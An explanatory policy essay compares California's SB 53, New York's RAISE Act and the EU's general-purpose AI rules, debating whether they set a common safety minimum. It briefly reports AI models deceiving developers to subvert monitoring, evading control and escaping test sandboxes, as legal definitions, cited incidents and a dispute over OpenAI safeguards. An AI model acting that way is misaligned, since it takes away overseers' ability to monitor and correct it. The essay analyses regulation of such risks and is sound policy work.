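# California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's general-purpose AI rules: do they set a common minimum for AI safety?

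## What the three laws are and why a common minimum might matter

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models impose duties on companies that train the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) took effect in January 2026, and the RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education) follows on 1 January 2027. The EU rules are part of the much broader AI Act, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026. All three cover roughly the same activities: assessing severe risks, writing down how the company handles them, disclosing information about new models, and reporting dangerous incidents to an authority.

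Supporters argue that these laws put competitors on equal terms. If every developer must test its models and disclose the results, none can get ahead by testing or disclosing less. A common minimum, usually called a "floor" in public debate, is a duty that every competing developer must meet, so that none gains by doing less. Some critics reply that a company could meet every duty and still release a dangerous model, because the laws set no level of safety. Others accept the aim but object that separate laws, with different deadlines and definitions, do not add up to one rule. Both disputes depend on terms with exact legal meanings and on a simple argument about competition that can be worked through with numbers.

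### The terms the laws use

A modern AI model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts repeatedly during training as it processes text, images and other data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Both state laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros, including those used for the developer's later modifications, such as fine-tuning. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of a leading AI chip of 2023, would take more than 3,000 years to perform that many, and 100,000 such chips running at full speed would take under twelve days. The EU's threshold is a tenth of that amount. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk" and puts heavier duties on its developer.

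Compute is only a proxy for danger, but a developer can estimate it before training begins. That predictability mattered to California's drafters. When the state's Department of Technology proposes new definitions, it must consider how well people can tell in advance whether the law will cover them, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute.

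A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to train one. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers. Companies that only use or build on someone else's model are in neither group. Davis Wright Tremaine's law firm guide *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) makes this point for New York.

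A safety framework, which the state laws call a "frontier AI framework", is a developer's written rules for managing severe risks. The developer names dangerous capabilities, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each. It then tests new models against the thresholds. When a model reaches one, the developer applies the protections in its framework, such as filters on the model's answers or tighter security around the weights, and decides whether they suffice for release. SB 53 lists ten subjects that a large developer's framework must address, including outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the response to incidents. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explain that SB 53 prescribes no standards or methods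 for the framework but requires a company to follow whatever it has written.

A system card, or model card, is a document that a developer publishes with a new model, usually describing the model's abilities, limits and test results. The state laws also require a transparency report when the model is released. Every frontier developer must report the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarize its risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. It may include all of this in its system card, so a document that companies already published by custom can now also satisfy this requirement.

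Internal use means a company's use of its own model before release, or without any release, for instance to write code or run experiments. Both state laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a model that never leaves the company triggers no transparency report. But a large developer's framework must still cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of these risks, by default every three months.

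The state laws define "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. A model that spreads false medical advice to millions of people falls outside the definition, however much harm it does.

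Every frontier developer must report four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require actual harm: theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth requires no harm and covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The EU defines its "serious incident" category differently.

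### An illustration of the competitive argument

Testing takes time and staff, so a developer that skips it can release sooner. In the hypothetical example below, two developers each choose whether to test a new model fully or skip the tests. Each figure is one developer's overall gain, counting sales, costs and the damage from accidents. The same figures apply to its rival.

| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
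|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | 6 | 2 |
| Developer skips | 8 | 4 |

If the rival tests, the developer gets 6 by testing and 8 by skipping the tests, because skipping lets it reach customers sooner. If the rival skips, the developer gets 2 by testing and 4 by skipping. Skipping brings 2 more in either case, so a developer that looks only at these totals skips, whatever it expects its rival to do. The rival reasons the same way, so both end up with 4 when both could have had 6. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

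A penalty for skipping lowers the payoff from skipping by the expected penalty, which is the penalty's size multiplied by the chance that a developer who skips will have to pay it. With an expected penalty of 3, a developer that skips gets 5 if its rival tests, less than the 6 from testing, and 1 if its rival also skips, less than the 2 from testing. Both developers now do better to test. With an expected penalty of 1, skipping is still better, by 7 to 6 and by 3 to 2. Testing becomes the better choice once the expected penalty exceeds 2, which was the advantage of skipping without a penalty. A fine of 10 is therefore enough if the chance of paying it is 30 percent, but too little if the chance is 10 percent.

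The same figures show why supporters want the minimum to be common. A law that covers only some developers can leave a developer that tests worse off than it would be with no law. If the expected penalty of 3 applies to only one developer, that developer tests, because it gets 6 instead of 5 if its rival tests and 2 instead of 1 if its rival skips testing. The rival, which the law does not cover, skips testing and gets 8. The regulated developer is left with 2, half of what it got when neither tested.

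This all assumes that developers gain by skipping tests. In reality, business customers may insist on testing, and an accident may ruin the company that caused it. If those reasons to test were worth more than 2 to each developer, both would test without any law, and a legal minimum would change little. The example doesn't show how strong the temptation to skip testing is.

### Disclosure duties, process duties and safety limits

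In the example, a developer that skips tests faces a penalty. Much of what the three laws require is different, and it would change the developers' choice in another way or not at all.

A disclosure duty requires a developer to tell the public or a regulator something, whatever the facts turn out to be. Incident reports and the transparency report both fall under this heading. A developer that has done little testing can comply by publishing a thin summary, so disclosure changes the example only through how readers respond. Suppose buyers learn which developer skipped testing and move business worth 3 from a lone skipper to the rival that tested. Each then gets 5, and a developer does better by testing whatever its rival does, getting 6 rather than 5 if the rival tests and 5 rather than 4 if the rival skips. If buyers move business worth only 1, a developer still does better by skipping,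 getting 7 rather than 6 if the rival tests and 4 rather than 3 if the rival skips.

In an intermediate case, buyers leave a developer that alone skips testing but do not switch to the rival that tests. A developer that expects its rival to test will then test (6 against 5), while one that expects its rival to skip will skip (4 against 2). Disclosure would keep developers testing if they already were, but would not be enough to get them to start. Confidential disclosure, such as the internal-use summaries that go to a state office, does not reach buyers, so it can matter only if officials act on what they read.

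A process duty requires a developer to take steps, such as testing or review, but not to reach a fixed result. Both state laws require a large frontier developer to publish its framework and to implement and comply with it, so the framework creates both disclosure and process duties. The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them and to assess and reduce the risks. Process duties fit the example most directly because they penalize skipping the test. But if a shallow test that costs almost nothing satisfies the law, a developer can get nearly the whole reward for skipping and owe no penalty.

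A safety limit forbids a developer from training, using or releasing a model whose risk is above a stated level. Without one, a developer might test its model fully, discover that it could help someone build a weapon, and release it anyway. The developer would have met its process duty, and publishing the result would meet its disclosure duty. Only a safety limit makes the release itself unlawful. The RAISE bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 banned deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but the final text dropped this limit. The Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group in Washington, describes the ban in *California’s SB 53*.

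A developer can also impose a limit on itself. If its framework promises not to release a model above a certain threshold, releasing one breaks the law in California and, from January, in New York. But the developer can later loosen or drop that promise, because both statutes let a large frontier developer change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

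### From voluntary promises to binding law

Companies made promises of this kind before any legislature required them. In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks defining the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. On paper the last promise was a safety limit, although each company would set the level itself. No authority could penalise a company that broke its promises.

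California's legislature was then working on SB 1047, a bill that would have gone well beyond the later laws in several respects. Before initial training began, a developer would have needed safety protocols, cybersecurity protections and the ability to shut the model down completely. It would also have needed annual independent audits and had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Singer and Phillips-Robins say critics attacked the bill for creating new liability for harm caused by AI and for requiring cloud computing companies to check their customers' identities. A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have overseen developers.

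Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected mainly that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, without considering whether the model was used in a high-risk setting. But he wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did nothing, provided that it rested on evidence. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that he announced on the same day that leading experts would help the state.

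Those experts delivered their final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), on 17 June 2025. It set out eight principles under the motto "trust but verify" and endorsed no bill. Trust here means building on the industry's expertise by having developers publish information about their systems, to standards that policymakers set. Verification means that someone else can check the developers' claims. The group recommended legal protection for whistleblowers and for outside researchers who evaluate models, and a system for reporting harms that appear after release.

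The group argued for transparency partly because it could help competition. Bommasani and colleagues found that the industry had not settled on norms for what to disclose and remained opaque in key areas, and they argued that greater transparency could advance "accountability, competition, and public trust". As in the earlier example, disclosure would let better-informed buyers reward the developer that tests. On Newsom's complaint about size, they called thresholds such as training compute imperfect but often necessary.

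In July 2025 the EU published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, states the duties of model developers in general terms, and the Code explains in more detail how a developer can show that it meets them. Signing the Code is optional, but the duties are binding. They began to apply in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The legislature cited the expert group in its findings and adopted several of the group's principles almost word for word. SB 53 dropped SB 1047's pre-training requirements, shutdown capability and annual audits, and it extended the deadline for most incident reports from 72 hours to 15 days. Singer, a lead writer of the expert report, and Phillips-Robins record that an earlier version of SB 53 included outside audits for some systems.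 California therefore enacted more of the "trust" than of the "verify", though it kept whistleblower protection and incident reporting. It also kept a compute threshold, the feature of SB 1047 that Newsom had criticised most, and added a revenue threshold. His criticism of using size to decide which models to regulate had far less effect on the final text than the general wish for lighter duties.

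California's legislature wrote in its findings that the major developers had already established safety frameworks voluntarily, as an industry best practice, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". New York's legislature adopted nearly the same sentence. These voluntary frameworks suggest that the large developers had reasons to act that the two-developer example leaves out, since no developer would have volunteered anything if the example described the industry exactly. They also suggest that lawmakers faced uneven effort rather than none. A legal minimum could still help by raising the weakest performers and stopping the stronger ones from slipping back to their level.

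New York enacted a similar law in two steps. Its legislature passed the RAISE bill in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers. In New York, a governor can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will then pass an agreed "chapter amendment". Lawmakers introduced this one on 6 January 2026, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment's official text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the whole article that Hochul signed in December and replaces it with a new one, whose core definitions match those of SB 53 almost word for word.

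The two state laws still differ. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, created an office within its Department of Financial Services to run the law, and gave that office power to write further rules. Wiley calls such provisions a marked departure from California's law and sees RAISE as "another unique state standard".

### What applies in December 2026 and what starts in 2027

Two of the three laws bind developers today. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Alston & Bird, 2026), and the Commission has been able to enforce the EU rules since August.

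New York has enacted RAISE, but the law is not yet in force. The state opened a registration portal on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), and large frontier developers must register there by 1 January. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November. From 1 January 2027, large frontier developers must have a published framework and a current disclosure statement on file in New York, and every frontier developer must give the state transparency and incident reports.

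From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information on the incidents it has reviewed. By the same date, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and "large frontier developer". Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, with requirements similar to California's plus independent compliance audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

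Congress has passed no law that displaces any of these. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the main federal attempts over the past year to override state AI laws: an executive order, a White House framework for legislation and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute. On 2 December, Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) still described the states as moving ahead without comprehensive federal legislation.

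## The case that the laws put competitors on equal terms

Supporters start from the uneven reporting that both state legislatures described in their findings. In the text that AGORA reproduces, California's legislature gave its remedy: "Mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting by frontier developers is required". New York's wrote almost the same sentence, with "disclosures" in place of "reporting". Each adjective addresses a weakness of voluntary reports, since a developer can decline to write one, choose headings that make comparison hard, or use it as an advertisement. California's legislature also wrote that policymakers can "align incentives" in a way that protects consumers and recognizes leading safety practices. A careful developer gets little recognition if nobody can tell its work from a rival's thin summary.

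In July 2025 the office of Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, issued a press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. It said the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments to establish a level playing field", referring to commitments that companies had made at the Seoul summit. Brookings's *What is California's AI safety law* likewise concluded that much of the law levels the playing field by codifying what major companies "already claim to follow". On this account, the law mainly affects companies that don't keep their promises.

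Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was more worried that the companies with the strongest practices would weaken them. Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, warning that without the law, competition could increasingly push developers to "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". It said the bill would create "a level playing field where disclosure is mandatory, not optional". Anthropic would have preferred a federal law but did not want to wait for one. A year later its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, still wanted common national standards for "public disclosure of testing and incident reporting", in a statement reprinted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

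Separate laws can put competitors on equal terms only if their requirements are similar. When Governor Hochul signed RAISE, she said it built on California's law to create "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", according to GovTech's *New York’s New AI Law Creates Oversight Office, Standards*. In her approval message, quoted by Berman and Oberfield (2025) in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, she faulted the original bill for imposing broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and promised frameworks with "standardized criteria". Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, found that both laws have the same core transparency requirements. They concluded that developers did not yet face the substantial extra compliance burden that opponents of state laws had predicted.

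The European Commission argued for the Code of Practice mainly on grounds of safety and legal certainty. In its July 2025 announcement, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, it said the aim was to make models on the European market safe and transparent. Companies that sign get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance in other ways. In the Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), officials added that, for signatories, they would focus enforcement on whether the company follows the Code. Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen invited "all general-purpose AI model providers" to adhere to it, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

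A company that refuses to sign the EU's Code of Practice gains no exemption from the rules, only a less certain way of proving compliance, which supports the argument that the rules put competitors on equal terms. The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the Commission's AI Office, "to facilitate a coherent application of the Code", according to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page. The taskforce could stop two signatories from reading the same duty in different ways.

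The best evidence that the American and European rules overlap is *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In it, Laura Caroli compared nine frameworks as they stood in June 2026 and found the same four measures in all of them: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. She called these "an emerging global baseline". That is looser than a common minimum, because the nine included the vetoed SB 1047, two pending bills, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. But SB 53, RAISE and the EU Code all contain the four measures, so a company could do much of the work once and use it in all three jurisdictions.

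### The argument step by step

A developer that publishes test results can lose business to rivals that publish nothing. Suppose a company reports that its new model gave useful answers to some questions about biological weapons, and that it then added filters. If a rival ran no such tests, or kept the results private, a hasty buyer may assume that the rival's model is safe. Publishing also takes staff time and shows competitors how the company tests.

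Only evidence can show how large this burden is. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said his company had managed to be open while being "a profitable and fast-growing company", and that other large companies could do the same, according to KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. His remark is good evidence that large rivals can bear the burden. It gives less support to Anthropic's warning about competitive pressure, since openness had apparently not hurt the company much. Better evidence for that warning would be a developer that shortened its tests or withheld results because a rival was about to release a model. Showing whether the laws have changed how developers compete depends largely on finding such cases.

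When every competitor must publish a risk summary, a missing one is a sign that a developer has broken the law, whereas before it might have been taken as a sign of a clean record. Both state laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. Without that ban, compulsory reports could favour the developers most willing to exaggerate.

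This step requires the duty to cover every competitor, which depends on which developers and models each law binds. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 but warned that its computing threshold might miss some powerful models. It also wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and protections. If each company must publish a summary but can make it very general, buyers will still struggle to compare companies. What developers have published therefore matters as much as how many must publish.

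A binding framework makes it harder for a developer to quietly abandon a safety commitment. Under a voluntary system, a developer that was running late could skip a promised test without disclosing it. In California, a large frontier developer must now either run the test or publicly change its framework, and customers, journalists and employees can question its reasons.

This works only if the framework contains promises specific enough that a developer could clearly break them. Whether it does depends on what testing and risk limits the laws require. Officials must also be able to detect a breach and willing to penalize it. Anthropic's 2026 revision of its own safety policy is a test of how much having to explain a change publicly deters a developer from making it.

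People outside a company can act on the evidence it publishes. A bank choosing between two models can ask why one developer used outside evaluators and the other did not. An insurer could charge more to cover a company whose report describes weak protections. Legislators can amend a law when reports reveal a danger it does not cover.

In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026) focus mainly on legislators, who they say face an "evidence dilemma": acting early may entrench bad rules, but waiting may leave the public exposed. They argue that SB 53 eases this dilemma by requiring companies to disclose the evidence behind their practices, which public bodies can then check. They call the law "a critical first step" and expect California to strengthen it. The Reason Foundation, in *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, makes a free-market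 case for the same design. It prefers disclosure and incident reporting to fixed technical requirements because they leave room to experiment while the field still lacks agreed standards.

California has already begun to reconsider its law. On 18 November 2026 Governor Newsom released recommendations that the state, rather than companies, set baseline standards and that independent bodies test models during training, development and deployment. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) links the recommendations to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments. The state was therefore responding to evidence, though it is not clear that the evidence came from reports made under SB 53.

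Customers and insurers see only part of what developers disclose, because California and New York exempt incident reports and summaries of risks from developers' internal use of their models from public-records laws. Phillips-Robins and Singer point out that neither law gives the officials who receive these documents a framework for analysing them. How well disclosure works depends on what developers must publish, when they must report incidents, and what regulators do with the reports.

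A common minimum also needs to cover companies wherever they are based, and supporters argue that California, New York and the EU together are too important for a leading developer to avoid. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) describes the two states as setting "de facto safety rules" for American frontier companies while Congress struggles to agree on federal standards. RAISE applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating even partly in New York, so it covers a company based elsewhere that offers its model there. The EU's rules apply to models placed on the European market.

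Disclosure duties are especially likely to benefit people outside the jurisdiction that imposes them. When a company publishes a report on its website to comply with California law, customers in Texas and Japan can read it too, at no extra cost to the company. A rule about how a product must work may not reach those customers, because the company could sell one version in California and another elsewhere.

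Supporters also argue that developers would struggle to leave. Rob Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, argued in December 2026 that the frontier companies could not realistically move all their researchers out of California within months. He was defending Newsom's much stronger proposals, and his reasoning assumes that AI systems may soon do nearly all the work of building their successors. Over several years a company could move its staff, though it would still want Californian customers. The claim that the laws reach every serious competitor fails if any of them can avoid these markets or falls outside the laws' definitions. Caroli found that the EU rules cover more models, risks and harms than any current state law, so the duties common to all three jurisdictions are narrower than the EU's rules.

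### The charge that large developers want to burden their rivals

Anthropic's support for SB 53 invites the suspicion that it wants to hold back smaller competitors at little cost to itself. Anthropic already publishes a framework and detailed system cards, so it has little to change, and many compliance costs are much the same whatever a company's size. A hypothetical cost of $5 million a year would be 5 percent of revenue for a company that earned $100 million, but only 0.01 percent for one that earned $50 billion.

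Anthropic tried to shape the legislation. It published its Frontier Model Transparency Framework as a recommendation to legislators while the main state bills were under discussion. Caroli compares nine documents and places the framework among the two lightest. People have also moved between the groups that argue for these laws and the companies the laws regulate. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead Newsom's expert group and co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, has since joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on that report, has joined OpenAI.

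Supporters reply that the heaviest duties fall only on large developers. The $100 million company in the example would be exempt from those duties unless its affiliates' revenue put it over the $500 million threshold. It would owe at most the basic release information and incident reports required of every frontier developer. RAISE's reporting penalties apply only to large frontier developers, which must also share the cost of running New York's new office. California's legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* quotes Hochul on "holding the biggest developers accountable".

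The technology industry did not act as if SB 53 favoured its largest companies. Two technology trade groups, CTA and Chamber of Progress, were lobbying against the bill when Anthropic endorsed it, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic endorses California’s AI safety bill, SB 53*. A California Assembly committee's analysis listed civil society, labour and AI safety groups as supporters alongside Anthropic. It also recorded late amendments that made the bill less demanding, including one under which risk assessments for internal models would no longer be public.

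Companies may accept such laws for a different selfish reason, to avoid stricter ones. Phillips-Robins and Singer note that many observers saw the rewriting of RAISE to match SB 53 as a concession to the technology industry. Anthropic's requests do not fully fit this explanation, since it asked for more detailed disclosure and for regulators to have the power to update the rules.

The revenue threshold does not help a large company whose safety programme is weaker than Anthropic's. That company would have to spend more to comply, which could benefit Anthropic. Supporters can accept this openly, because they take a level playing field to mean that developers that do less must catch up with those that do more.

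## The case that the laws set no minimum level of safety

Critics who find the laws too weak question whether they give a lagging developer any standard to catch up to. California and New York require a developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, but let the developer decide how much risk the framework allows. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, on "how low the floor SB 53 sets is". He says a company must "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan" of its choice, which it can change when it likes, and not violate the plan or lie about it.

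### Each developer writes its own standard

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) takes this objection furthest in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). ARI argues that SB 53 requires no "level of sufficiency", so a large company could write that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. SB 53 itself would not require the company to reduce a serious danger it found in a model already on the market; only a promise in the company's own framework could.

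ARI preferred the version of the RAISE bill that New York's legislature passed, which would also have required reasonable safeguards. Governor Hochul's rewrite removed that requirement and the ban on unreasonably risky models, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). ARI's complaint about California therefore now applies to New York too.

Two developers could publish respectable frameworks that require very different amounts of work. This is more likely than a company openly dismissing catastrophic risks, because open dismissal would invite ridicule and perhaps a stricter law. For example, one developer might promise that outside biologists will test each model for a month and that it will hold back any model that helps novices plan an attack, while another might promise that its own staff will run an automated quiz and consider the results. Both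 could fully meet the same legal duty, which is to publish their frameworks and follow them.

Companies' safety frameworks differ widely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On governance, which includes risk officers, audits and board oversight, Anthropic scored 49 percent, OpenAI 35, xAI 16, Meta 15 and Google DeepMind 12. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) named these five as the only developers SB 53 would regulate, and nothing in the law requires the other four to match Anthropic. The scores date from before the law took effect, and they measure written commitments, which may not match what a company does.

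Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors. If a framework lets a developer drop a protection once a rival has released a similar model without it, then after one careless release, every developer with such a clause could do the same without breaking its framework. The state could enforce these frameworks and still permit the race to weaken protections that it wanted to prevent.

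Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) argues that SB 53 requires companies to state what they are doing but not to prove that it works. The law doesn't define an adequate risk assessment or forbid companies to release a model that fails one. The article points out that financial disclosure did not prevent the crash of 2008 and that nutrition labels have not ended obesity. These examples show that disclosure can fall well short of solving a problem, but it may still have helped, since nobody knows how much worse things would have been without it.

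Some industry opponents of SB 53 made a similar complaint. An analyst for Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, said the bill "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm", according to Semafor's *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks*.

The objection is weaker in Europe, where the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to reduce that risk. Companies that sign the Code of Practice must also give the AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. Developers there have less freedom to decide what their frameworks cover, though they still have a large say in how much risk they will accept.

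### The leading developers were already doing most of it

On this view, California's legislature mostly wrote down what the industry was already doing in 2025. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that the requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, most frontier developers except Meta had also signed the EU's Code, which requires safety frameworks and model documentation but doesn't require companies to publish them in full. All twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues scored, including Meta and xAI, had published a framework before California's law took effect.

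But *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025) points out that the duties also require developers that had not followed best practice to be open, such as xAI, which critics had faulted for opaque safety testing.

Supporters see a minimum as a way to raise standards at the least careful developers, and it can also help a careful developer that changes nothing. In the earlier two-developer example, a developer that tests gets 2 if its rival skips the tests and 6 if its rival tests too, so it gains 4 if a law makes the rival test. But if the rival can comply by publishing a framework and testing no more than before, the careful developer still gets 2.

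Early evidence suggests that xAI, a company that supporters expected the law to push toward higher standards, has loosened more commitments than it has tightened. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced individual commitments from one version of each company's framework to the next. Between xAI's versions of December 2025 and June 2026, 24 commitments became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document, while ten became stronger and ten were added. Zhu found no published account of the changes. This doesn't establish a breach, because Zhu counts changes to single commitments, while California's duty to publish a justification applies to material modifications of the framework as a whole. The classification also has limits, since language models did much of the coding and no second person coded the changes independently.

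SB 53 also did not lock in leading developers' safety practices. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain danger levels, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. This supports the argument that voluntary practices don't last. It also supports the critics' claim that the law sets no minimum, because SB 53 leaves developers free to drop such promises openly.

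### A precise promise is easier to break than a vague one

In California, a large developer that breaks its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The company can break only the promises it has made, so how it words the framework affects its legal risk. Two hypothetical developers might both worry that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon.

The precise developer writes that outside experts will test every model for at least 200 hours before release, and that it will not release a model that raises novices' success rate on a weapons-planning test by more than 10 percentage points. The vague developer writes that it will assess biological risks "as appropriate" and apply suitable protections.

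A rival then announces a launch, and both developers hurry. After 120 hours of outside testing, which showed a rise of 14 points, each adds a filter and releases its model. The precise developer has broken two promises, because it stopped testing 80 hours early and exceeded its limit by 4 points. Anyone with the test records can confirm this. The vague developer did the same and took the same risk, yet it can argue that it kept its word, and it could have argued this after only 20 hours of testing.

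A company lawyer can roughly estimate the cost of the precise wording. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance each year that commercial pressure leads the company to break both promises, and a 50 percent chance that it then pays the maximum penalty for each. The expected cost is 0.2 × 0.5 × $2 million, or $200,000 a year. The vague wording costs almost nothing, so the law has made it more expensive for the company to tell the public exactly what it will do.

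But $200,000 is less than 0.04 percent of the revenue of any company above the $500 million threshold. One extra customer who chose the precise developer because its promises could be checked might bring in more than the fine. The small sum also puts two common criticisms in tension. If the fines are trivial, as Stanford Law School's article suggests they may be, they do little to deter a company from breaking a promise, but they also give it little reason to avoid making a precise one. Fear of being publicly found to have broken the law is probably a stronger motive for vagueness than the fine. The precise developer can also avoid a breach by amending its framework before the release, replacing "200 hours" with "as appropriate" and publishing its reasons.

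In February 2026 OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed over wording of this kind. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said OpenAI's framework required special safeguards to stop such a model from acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not applied them. OpenAI denied any violation, Nolan reports. It called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI judged that the model could not, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. Even if Calvin is right, the wording gave OpenAI a defence that clearer wording would have ruled out.

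The ban on materially false statements may also encourage companies to say less. In a discussion below the explainer *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, one reader argued that companies would be safest not discussing catastrophic risk in interviews and blog posts. Others replied that companies can't stay silent altogether, because they must publish their frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. Those requirements do less to prevent silence in interviews than in official documents.

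California considered a partial remedy. Under the July 2025 draft of SB 53, starting in 2030, outside auditors would have checked each year whether developers were following their own protocols, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis. The auditors would also have had to certify that the protocols were clear enough to judge compliance. The legislature removed the audits before it passed the bill.

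Companies also loosen their wording for reasons that may be unrelated to legal risk. Google DeepMind once set a threshold at AI "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" research and development compared with 2020–2024. A later version kept "substantially accelerating" but replaced the figure and dates with "historical rates". In its announcement, the company said it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Zhu, who found this change, does not attribute it to any law.

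### Public criticism, New York's wording and later laws

Supporters reply that outsiders can at least see and criticise vague promises. The Midas Project built its case against OpenAI by comparing two documents the company had published. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company matching the best commitment among the twelve on each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median of 18. A customer or journalist can therefore ask a company why it won't make a commitment that a competitor has already made. Supporters also cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public ratings, especially when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators.

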